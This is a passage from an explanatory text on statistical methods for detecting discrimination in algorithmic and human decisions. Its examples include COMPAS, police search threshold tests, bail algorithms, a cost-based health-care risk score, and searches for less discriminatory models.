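ProPublica's counts fit the formula. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but shared Black defendants' PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would have been about 27%. Most of the gap between the actual false positive rates, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, therefore follows from the difference in base rates.

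Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are meant as probabilities. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't reoffend. Let x be the average score of those who reoffend and y the average score of those who do not. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

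p = px + (1 − p)y, and therefore p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0, so the right-hand side is zero divided by zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if all three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to human judgement.

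These results weaken ProPublica's argument, since a gap in false positive rates would appear even if the developer had done everything right. But they don't show that COMPAS was fair. Software that gave everyone their group's base rate as a score, 50% for one group and 30% for the other, would be perfectly calibrated. With a cutoff of 40%, it would also label everyone in the first group high risk and no one in the second.

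Unequal error rates can also lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova considers a policy that adds a fixed penalty for anyone labeled high-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between groups in average penalty equals the fixed penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If the label added ten months in custody, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts. This would be true even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

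The base rates can also be disputed, because they are based on arrests rather than crimes. None of the four measures shows how race came to affect the scores; finding that out requires a causal analysis.

### The outcome test and infra-marginality

Economists were comparing groups' later outcomes long before COMPAS. Gary Becker argued that if a bank held Black applicants to a higher standard, it would approve only exceptionally creditworthy ones, so its Black borrowers would repay more often than its white borrowers. This comparison is called an *outcome test*. In effect, it compares the PPV of the bank's approvals across groups, with repayment as the predicted outcome. For police searches, a lower rate can suggest bias. If officers find contraband less often on the Black drivers they search than on the white drivers they search, they may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

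A major advantage of the outcome test is that the analyst does not need to know everything the bank knew about its applicants. Without that information, a benchmark test can mistake a difference in creditworthiness for bias. Becker reasoned that even if one group is less creditworthy overall, the applicants an unbiased bank approves should repay at the same rate regardless of group.

Approved applicants from different groups can repay at different rates even when a bank applies the same cutoff to everyone. Suppose a bank approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In group A, half of the approved applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 60% chance, so 75% repay. In group B, the chances are 70% and 50%, so 60% repay. An analyst using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the bank held group A to a higher standard.

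This problem is called *infra-marginality*. A double standard is a difference in cutoffs, but the average repayment rate also depends on how far above the cutoff people are. The bank's estimate for every applicant in this example could be exactly right, so the example also shows how a calibrated score can fail predictive parity.

Infra-marginality can arise wherever groups have different distributions of risk. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) describes this problem in medical testing. If a larger share of Black patients' tests came back positive, doctors might have been waiting for stronger signs of infection before testing them. But infection was also much more common in Black populations, so the share could have been larger even if doctors used the same standard to decide whom to test.

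One response is to look only at borderline cases, the people whom the decision-maker only just approved. But *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that outcomes in these cases reveal bias only if the decision-maker acts as though following a cutoff rule. The cutoff may differ between judges and between races, but it can't depend on anything the analyst can't see. A judge who is more willing to release defendants with jobs or young children breaks this condition if the analyst lacks that information. The test can then give the wrong answer even if having a job is unrelated to race.

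### Estimating the cutoffs

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) tried to estimate the cutoffs themselves for police searches of drivers. The cutoff is the probability of finding contraband at which an officer decides to search.

Search rates and success rates alone are not enough to infer the cutoffs. In an invented example, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Cutoffs of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers would produce these figures, and would discriminate against red drivers. But if officers could tell guilty and innocent blue drivers apart more easily, cutoffs of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers would produce the same figures. Blue drivers would then face the discrimination, although the benchmark test and the outcome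 test would both indicate discrimination against red drivers.

The *threshold test* deals with this by adding assumptions about how each search comes about:

1. An officer stops a driver and estimates the probability that the driver has contraband. For each race and police department, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, one for its mean and one for its spread.
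2. The officer searches if the probability is at or above the department's cutoff for drivers of that race.
3. The search finds contraband with exactly the estimated probability.

Every combination of race and department has three unknowns (the mean, the spread and the cutoff) but only two observed rates. Four racial groups and 100 departments give 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that each curve's mean and spread depend on one effect for race and another for department, which cuts the unknowns to 606. A Bayesian model estimates which values best fit the data and how uncertain those estimates are.

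They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test on its own suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, since searches of them succeed less often than searches of white drivers, but the threshold test finds almost no difference in the cutoffs. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated cutoffs of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. If those estimates are right, the bias is against Black drivers and the outcome test gets the direction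 wrong. The tests may disagree because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches usually succeed more often.

Simoiu and colleagues also ran the test with the day of the week in place of race, and again with the season. As expected, it found only small differences. When they kept only searches based on probable cause, the gap remained, with cutoffs of 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. But the records did not include the suspected offence. Officers might search on weaker evidence when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana, and might suspect Black drivers of carrying cocaine more often. The test would then show a racial double standard even though the standard depended on the suspected offence, not on race.

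The bigger weakness is that the test depends on the model. The first two columns of percentages in the table are observed, but the last comes partly from the assumed shape of the curves. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds the practical objection that few people outside statistics could carry out the test properly.

### Combining the benchmark and outcome tests

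A simpler approach is to run both older tests and draw a conclusion only when they agree. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, call this the *robust outcome test*. For a bank, it indicates discrimination against a group if the bank approves members of that group less often and those it approves repay more often. In the example with repayment rates of 75% and 60%, the outcome test indicated discrimination against group A. If the bank had approved a larger share of group A, the benchmark test would indicate discrimination against the other group, and the combined test would be inconclusive.

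Agreement is not always enough, as the red and blue drivers show. Gaebler and Goel prove that it is enough under a condition called the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. If all applicants are lined up by their chance of repaying, the property holds when group B's share of the applicants at each point only rises, or only falls, along the line.

The proof relies on two consequences of this property. Whatever the cutoff, the group with the higher base rate has at least as large a share of its members above it, and those members repay at least as often on average. Now suppose that the bank's cutoff for group B is the same as group A's, or lower:

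- If B has the higher base rate, the bank approves B at least as often as A, so the benchmark test can't indicate discrimination against B.
- If B has the lower base rate, B's approved applicants repay no more often than A's, so the outcome test can't indicate discrimination against B.

Lowering B's cutoff further only strengthens both results, because it admits more people from B and the extra people are less likely to repay. So at least one test is always right, although the analyst may not know which. If both indicate discrimination against B, its cutoff must be higher than A's.

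Gaebler and Goel estimated the distribution of risk by race in data on online loan applicants, COMPAS scores, police stops in New York and law students taking the bar exam. The property held approximately in all four datasets. They then simulated decisions using these distributions and a wide range of cutoffs. When the combined test gave a conclusive result, it was nearly always right, while the outcome test alone often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-maker had favoured.

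This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The researchers had to estimate risk from datasets that contained less information than the decision-makers had. They could train their loan model only on people who had received a loan.

The property is most likely to fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in another. In *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel give an example of a bank that uses the same cutoff, a 50% chance of repaying, for two groups. It approves 50% of the red group and 38% of the blue group. Of those approved, 62% of the red group and 67% of the blue group repay. Both tests wrongly indicate discrimination against the blue group. The blue group's chances of repaying are more spread out, so it has more applicants who are clearly bad risks and more who are clearly good ones.

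They mainly applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops made in 2022 by 56 California law enforcement agencies. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have indicated discrimination against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies, which is hard to reconcile with most earlier research on police searches.

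The California records lacked the detail needed to check the monotone likelihood ratio property directly, so the conclusion relies partly on how well the property held in New York. The match is imperfect because the New York data covers pedestrians and the California data covers mostly drivers. Even so, the combined test needs much weaker assumptions than the threshold test and uses only two rates for each group.

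An inconclusive result doesn't rule out discrimination. When base rates are far apart, the group with the higher base rate will often have both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate, even if the bank discriminates moderately against one of the groups. The test also doesn't measure how large the difference in cutoffs is. With small samples, the analyst should run a one-tailed significance test on the approval gap and another on the repayment gap, then use the larger p-value, because the conclusion requires both gaps to be real.

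### When the score and cutoff are known

These methods were designed mostly for human decision-makers, whose estimates and cutoffs are hidden. If software turns a score into a decision at a fixed cutoff, an analyst with access can read both the score and the cutoff, without inferring the cutoff from search rates or assuming the shape of a curve. The software also satisfies the cutoff rule that Canay and colleagues require, at least for its own score.

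The remaining step is to check whether a score means the same thing in each group. Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that applies one cutoff to scores that underestimate how often one group repays. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 0.5, 50% of group A would repay and 60% of group B would. If the bank sets its cutoff at 0.5, it requires a 60% chance of repayment from group B but only 50% from group A. This is a double standard, even though the bank applies the same cutoff to everyone and may not be aware of the problem. It can happen when an input predicts repayment differently in the two groups and the model doesn't account for the difference.

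To check for this, the analyst sorts people into narrow bands of scores, calculates each group's outcome rate within each band, and tests whether the rates differ by more than chance would explain. The bands nearest the cutoff matter most, because a small error there changes the decision. Wide bands reintroduce infra-marginality, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently within a band. For example, COMPAS's high-risk category covers scores from 8 to 10, so part of the gap between women's and men's outcome rates in that category could arise if a larger share of the men scored 10.

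An algorithm can pass this check and still be biased. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which lenders ignored evidence that individual applicants were creditworthy in order to justify denying loans to racial minorities. A score based only on neighbourhood could be calibrated for every group yet treat many creditworthy applicants as bad risks.

A person often makes the final decision after seeing the score, as judges do with COMPAS. The analyst then can't infer much about the judge's cutoff from the software's. An outcome test on the judge's decisions measures the combined effect of the score and the judge, so the analyst has to test the score separately before blaming the software.

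### When outcomes are missing for people who were turned down

A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. False positive and false negative rates for all applicants depend on those missing outcomes, and so does calibration at scores where the bank rejects almost everyone. The problem does not affect an outcome test of the bank's own approvals, which needs only the borrowers' repayment records.

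Using only the available outcomes can make an unbiased score look biased. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same risk score, and 40 in each group would commit misconduct if released. A judge releases all the white defendants but detains 50 of the Black defendants, including 30 of the 40 who would commit misconduct. The records show misconduct by 40% of the released white defendants and 20% of the released Black defendants. An analyst using only these records would conclude that the score exaggerates Black defendants' risk, though it was equally accurate for both groups.

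Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found a way to correct for this when many decision-makers handle similar cases. They used 595,186 New York City cases, which the courts had assigned almost at random to 268 bail judges. They trained an algorithm to predict pretrial misconduct, meaning a failure to appear in court or an arrest for a new crime, and had it recommend releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did, 73%. The algorithm did not receive the defendants' race, ethnicity or sex. The correction works as follows:

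1. For each judge and each race, calculate the share of defendants released and the share of those released who committed misconduct.
2. Plot one against the other. Since the judges received similar defendants, differences between them mostly reflect how lenient they were.
3. Extend the trend to a judge who releases everyone. The misconduct rate at that point estimates the rate for all defendants of that race, including those whom judges actually detained.
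4. Do the same for the share of released defendants who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also have released. Dividing this by the result of step 3 gives the algorithm's release rate among defendants who would commit misconduct.

An estimated 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. In step 4, the estimated shares of all defendants who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release were 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing these shares by the misconduct rates shows that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the racial gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Averaged over defendants who would and would not commit misconduct, the algorithm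 recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, compared with a gap of 10.4 points before taking misconduct into account.

Missing outcomes made little difference here. An estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower, a borderline statistically significant difference. Missing outcomes may matter more where decision-makers reject most people, as many employers do.

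*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimated that judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants overall, and at least 4.2 points more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. By this measure, the algorithm would have treated the two groups less equally than the judges did.

Whether this measure captures bias is disputed for the same reason as in the COMPAS case. It averages gaps in error rates, and because the misconduct rates differ by nine points, even a well-calibrated score would usually show a gap. Arnold and colleagues defend the measure by interpreting disparate impact in law as unequal treatment of people with the same potential for the relevant outcome. Under that interpretation, accurate predictions can still have an unlawful effect. But nobody knows a defendant's misconduct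 potential at the bail hearing, so an algorithm that made the best possible use of the available information could still fail by this measure, and it seems odd to call that a flaw in the algorithm. The gap still harms the people affected, though, and a court might reasonably want to know whether another rule could reduce it.

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the same New York judges to adjust the algorithm's inputs so that they no longer differed systematically between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This removed the gap by their measure. It also made the predictions more accurate, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes.

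The correction requires several decision-makers who are assigned cases nearly at random, including some lenient enough that the trend doesn't have to be extrapolated far. Few employers or lenders meet these conditions. They could instead accept a small random sample of applicants from below the cutoff and record their outcomes. A lender would lose money on some of those loans, but it could measure the repayment rates directly.

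## Checking the prediction target, the inputs and the control variables

Error rates and calibration compare an algorithm's scores with recorded outcomes, which computer scientists call *labels*, so neither can reveal bias in the labels. Label bias often arises because developers want to predict something hard to measure, such as illness, but train the model on something easier to measure, such as medical bills.

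### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example of label bias comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many hospitals and insurers use an algorithm to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

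In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, showed that one of the largest of these algorithms was biased against Black patients. The hospital they studied automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Unlike most outside investigators, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and label as well as the patients' later medical records. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Race was not among the inputs. Three comparisons exposed the fault:

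1. *Health at the same score.* At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.
2. *Cost at the same score.* Here the groups were nearly equal. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the following year and white patients cost $4,995.
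3. *Cost at the same level of health.* Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

The label was total medical cost, and the algorithm was well calibrated for it. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. An auditor who checked calibration only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

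To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study does not settle why spending differed. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may still find it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, so it may miss illnesses in people who see doctors less often. If so, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are useful partly because they depend less on a doctor's judgement.

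### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label from one model to the next.

| Label | Share of all costs among the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
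| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This is strong evidence about the cause, because nothing else differed between the models. It also weakens the defence that cost is the right thing to predict because a hospital runs the programme to save money. These programmes save money mostly by preventing emergencies, and even the model that predicted avoidable cost selected a much larger share of Black patients than the one that predicted total cost.

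The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

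The researchers did not measure who would benefit most from the programme. Like the hospitals, they assumed the sickest patients would, which is plausible but could be wrong for some illnesses.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) examines whether correcting the bias reduces accuracy. It uses part of the hospital's data to build alternative scores that predict the number of health conditions, and the rest to compare them with the original score at the same 97th-percentile cutoff. Even among simple linear models, some alternatives were both fairer and more accurate at identifying ill patients. By that measure of accuracy, the hospital did not face a trade-off.

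Other labels have similar problems. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues say in *Algorithmic Accountability* that arrests may overstate offending in neighbourhoods with heavier policing, and that hours at the office may understate the productivity of people who work efficiently around childcare. Label bias is harder to prove in these cases because the investigator needs a second, better measure of the outcome, and one is harder to find. Hospitals have blood tests, but courts have no comparable record of crimes that never led to an arrest.

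### Too few controls and too many

Investigators usually test whether a disparity is justified by *controlling* for other variables, which means comparing people who are alike on them. A regression does this for many variables at once. The result depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses.

*Omitted-variable bias* occurs when the investigator leaves out a legitimate predictor. In the invented hiring screen, the overall gap was 15 percentage points. But among applicants with experience, the software recommended 80% of group A and 75% of group B, and among those without, it recommended 30% and 25%. Leaving out experience makes a five-point gap look like a 15-point gap. With only 1,000 applicants, the remaining five points could be due to chance (a test combining the two comparisons gives z ≈ 1.8).

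*Included-variable bias* is the opposite error, in which the investigator controls for something that has no legitimate bearing on the decision. Suppose further data confirm the five-point gap, and the investigator also controls for whether applicants listed a team sport on their CVs.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, sport | 180 of 200 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
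| Experience, no sport | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| No experience, sport | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| No experience, no sport | 20 of 100 (20%) | 45 of 225 (20%) |

The gap disappears after controlling for sport only because the software rewards sport and group A plays more of it. If sport has nothing to do with the job, the company has no good reason for the gap, and controlling for sport has hidden it. The table still helps explain how the gap arises, since it suggests that the software does not respond to group membership itself. It does not show whether sport is a mediator that the company may use.

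In Griggs v. Duke Power, Black workers challenged in court the company's rule requiring a high-school diploma for its better jobs. Black workers were less likely than white workers to have one. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared Black and white workers with the same education, and so removed the effect of the rule.

Adding every available variable is therefore no safer than adding none, because it reduces the risk of omitting an important variable but increases the risk of including a proxy.

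### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung, Corbett-Davies, Shroff, Goel and a co-author propose a way around this problem in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*. They control for one variable, the estimated probability of the outcome that the decision is meant to be about. The method has three steps:

1. Take past cases in which the outcome is known, and train a model to estimate each person's risk, μ, from all the available information, including race.
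2. Use the model to estimate μ for everyone in a separate set of cases. Then fit a regression that predicts the decision from group and risk alone:

   Pr(decision = yes) = logit⁻¹(θ_group + g(μ))

3. Work out how much the result would change if the risk estimates were wrong.

The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The curve g describes how decisions change with risk, and a simple choice is g(μ) = θ₀ + θ₁ log[μ/(1 − μ)]. If the analyst sets θ_group to zero for white people, then exp(θ_group) for Black people is an odds ratio, the odds of a "yes" for Black people divided by the odds for white people who pose the same risk.

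An irrelevant variable can do little harm here. Hair colour may be correlated with race, but if it does not predict the outcome, it hardly changes μ, so it cannot account for a disparity.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon, so the relevant risk is the probability of finding one. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to those for white pedestrians.

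| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All variables recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything removed most of the disparity, partly because officers often recorded "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for risk instead made the disparity larger than in the raw figures. The model estimated that 2.7% of the white pedestrians officers stopped had weapons, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had frisked people according to risk, they would have frisked white pedestrians more often.

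The researchers also simulated officers who ignored race but relied on the same poor clues. The true risk-adjusted odds ratios were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. Risk-adjusted regression recovered them almost exactly, while the regression with every control found hardly any difference. Both answers were correct in a sense. The simulated officers did not treat anyone differently because of race, which lawyers would call disparate treatment, but their decisions had a disparate impact, meaning a racial disparity that risk could not justify.

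#### Information that nobody recorded

Officers may notice things they don't record, such as a nervous answer. To test whether this could explain the disparity, the researchers assumed a hidden yes-or-no trait and varied three quantities: how much the trait raises the odds of a frisk, how much it raises the odds of finding a weapon, and how common it is in each racial group. They recalculated the disparity for every combination within a chosen range and reported the smallest and largest results.

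They allowed the trait to be as common or rare as necessary, and to triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians with the same risk. To check whether tripling was a high enough limit, they took simulated data and deleted 20 variables describing the reasons for each stop. The range they calculated still contained the true disparity. This is reassuring, though real officers might have relied on something more informative than those 20 variables. A later version of the method replaces the three quantities with one, the average gap between true and estimated risk, which should be easier for a court to discuss.

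Risk-adjusted regression has other limits. It uses outcomes only for people whom officers frisked, so it has the selective labels problem. It assumes that risk is the only legitimate consideration, but a police department might argue that frisks in high-crime areas deter people from carrying weapons. Controlling for location partly addresses that argument but may reintroduce included-variable bias. A single odds ratio can also hide a reversal between risk levels. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but the opposite was true for high-risk pedestrians.

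The method also inherits any bias in the label. In the hospital study, controlling for predicted cost would have made the scores look fair.

### The input accountability test

Bartlett and colleagues examine an algorithm's inputs one at a time. They base their *input accountability test* on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case about a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for guards. The prison system said that the job required strength, which it could have tested directly. The Supreme Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but held that the prison system had not shown how height and weight related to the amount of strength guards needed.

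In their first example, six men and six women apply to be guards. The job requires a strength of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and only the men meet the height requirement. Two of the men are too weak for the job, and two of the women are strong enough. Height is correlated with strength, but the errors from using it to select guards all favour men.

To run the test, an analyst needs past employees' height, strength and sex. The analyst first estimates how much of the variation in height strength can explain:

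Height = α × Strength + ε

The remainder, ε, is the part of a person's height that strength does not explain. The analyst then checks whether this remainder differs by sex:

ε = β₀ + β₁ × Female + random error

If β₁ differs significantly from zero, height fails the test, and Bartlett and colleagues would remove it from the model. If the employer uses a height cutoff, the analyst replaces height with a yes-or-no variable and uses a logistic regression in the first step.

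They tried this on 800 simulated prison employees, 256 of them women. Mean strength was 62 for the women and 68 for the men. A height cutoff of 5 feet 10 inches failed the test because, after accounting for strength, women were about 35 percentage points less likely than men to reach it. A cutoff based on muscle mass, which they simulated as strength plus random noise, passed because the corresponding difference was about one point and not statistically significant.

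An input can pass the input accountability test even if fewer women than men meet the requirement, as long as the difference reflects strength. But an input that passes may not be calibrated. Among the simulated employees, men with a muscle-mass score of 64 have an average strength of about 65, while women with that score average about 63, because the score is noisy and the women are less strong on average. The test compares people with the same true strength, while calibration compares people with the same score, and a noisy input usually cannot satisfy both when the groups' averages differ. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict.

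#### Large samples and faulty targets

As with selection rates, very large samples can make a tiny difference statistically significant. Bartlett and colleagues repeated the muscle-mass test on two million simulated employees and found a statistically significant difference of only 0.13 percentage points between men and women, even though they had built no bias into the measure. They suggest also calculating a *d-value*, here the probability that the input penalises a randomly chosen woman relative to a randomly chosen man. It was about 50%, the same as chance.

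A mismeasured target is a more serious problem. Suppose the prison has no strength measurements and uses managers' performance ratings instead, and the managers underrate strong women. The ratings then contain the same kind of error that the test is supposed to find. Because the ratings serve as the "legitimate" target, an input that reproduces women's undeserved shortfall may pass the test.

The researchers propose testing the target as if it were an input, using another measure that they believe is unbiased. In their simulation, they regressed the performance ratings on muscle mass and correctly detected the managers' bias: women's ratings were 8.9 points lower, relative to men's, than muscle mass would predict. But the second measure has to be precise as well as unbiased. Muscle mass is an imperfect measure of strength, so controlling for it removes only part of the real difference in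 strength between the sexes. With the noise in this simulation, fair ratings would still have shown a gap of roughly 1.3 points, enough to fail the test in a sample of 800. The test can therefore find bias in a fair target, and it can also miss real bias.

The test is also easier to apply to a model with a few inputs than to one that combines thousands. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that analysts could extend it to combinations of inputs, but they do not work out how.

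### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Another approach is to look for a model that does the same job about as well with a smaller disparity. Such a model is the *less discriminatory alternative* that a plaintiff must identify at the last step of a disparate-impact case.

Such models are often available because many models can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people, which is called *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes from this that less discriminatory alternatives exist for nearly all algorithms that have a disparate impact.

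Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, used a simple search to find models with less disparity on Adult, a standard dataset drawn from US census records. They trained a model up to 100 times, each time on a different random sample of the training data, and chose the version with the smallest disparity on a separate set of people. When they tested the chosen models on a third set, the average disparity fell as the number of attempts rose, with no loss of performance. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times, so the result on this dataset is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not hold on others.

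The third set matters because a searcher can easily find a model that looks better on data they have already seen. In an extreme example from Laufer and colleagues, a lender has records of old borrowers and a list of new applicants. A rule that approves exactly those old borrowers who repaid, and every new applicant, would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless. In court, a plaintiff may already have seen all the available data, so Laufer and colleagues say that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate, and to have a significantly smaller disparity, on people it has not yet scored.

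#### Whether accuracy requires a disparity

A company may reply that any accurate model must select more people from the group with the higher base rate. Laufer and colleagues show that this is true only of extremely accurate models. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ reflects the cost of selecting the wrong people. A rule with no disparity and at least the same utility exists whenever the original model's utility is no higher than

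U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, b₁ and b₂ are their base rates (with b₁ the higher), and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people.

Suppose there are 500 people in each group, 60% of group A and 40% of group B are suitable, and λ is 1. A perfect model would select 300 people from group A and 200 from group B, with a utility of 1. Turning away 100 suitable people from group A would make the numbers selected equal and lower the utility to 0.8. A model with no disparity could therefore, in principle, replace any model with a utility of 0.8 or less without lowering the utility. For example, a model that selects 70% of suitable people and 30% of unsuitable people has a utility of 0.4.

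This refutes the argument that arithmetic alone makes the disparity unavoidable. It does not show that anyone could build the alternative, because the calculation assumes the decision-maker already knows who is suitable. Finding the least discriminatory model is also *NP-hard*, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But Laufer and colleagues prove that someone with full information about the population could efficiently find a model very close to the best one, so this difficulty is a weak reason not to search.

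#### Proving that an alternative exists without building it

Training a comparable model can require more data and computing power than plaintiffs have, and companies often refuse to share their models because they are trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the *Pareto frontier*, the curve that shows the best performance achievable at each level of disparity. If the company's model is far from the curve, better alternatives should exist.

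The plaintiff would train as few as seven small models, fit a formula to their results, and use it to estimate where the curve lies for a model as large as the company's. The company would still have to provide a small sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. In simulations, the formula worked even when some of its assumptions were false. But Cen and colleagues tested it only on small, synthetic examples, and the formula covers only one measure of performance and one of disparity. A judge might reasonably want to see it work on real hiring or lending data before relying on it.

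#### What a search can prove

A convincing alternative model proves that the company could have had a smaller disparity without worse performance. It does not identify which input caused the disparity, and it may not show that the company did anything wrong. Suppose a company develops two models that look equally good, picks one at random, and learns from later applicants that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues point out that a plaintiff could present the other model as an alternative, although the company could not have known about its smaller disparity when it chose. The later data give the company a good reason to switch models, but they are weak evidence that its original choice was careless.

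Failing to find an alternative proves less than finding one. The searcher may have tried too few models, or kept an input that a better search would have replaced. A thorough search across different inputs and types of model is better evidence than a few retraining runs, but it can't rule out every alternative.

The result also depends on how much less accurate an alternative is allowed to be. Bartlett and colleagues imagine a job that involves regularly lifting 40 pounds. The employer asks applicants to lift 70 pounds once, which predicts with 90% accuracy whether they can do the job but rejects many women who could. A 50-pound test is 85% accurate and has no disparity. If an alternative has to be at least as accurate, as Laufer and colleagues propose, the employer can keep the 70-pound test. Bartlett and colleagues think this is wrong and cite a case about transit police who had to run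 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. The appeals court required the employer to show that the cutoff measured the minimum qualifications for the job, rather than assume that fitter was always better.

Even a perfect search can miss label bias if it measures accuracy against the faulty label. In the hospital study, the patients chosen by the model that predicted total cost accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by the model that predicted chronic conditions. A search that required equal accuracy in predicting cost would have rejected the second model, although the patients it chose accounted for more of the illness and included nearly twice the share of Black patients.

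## Changing the group signal in the input

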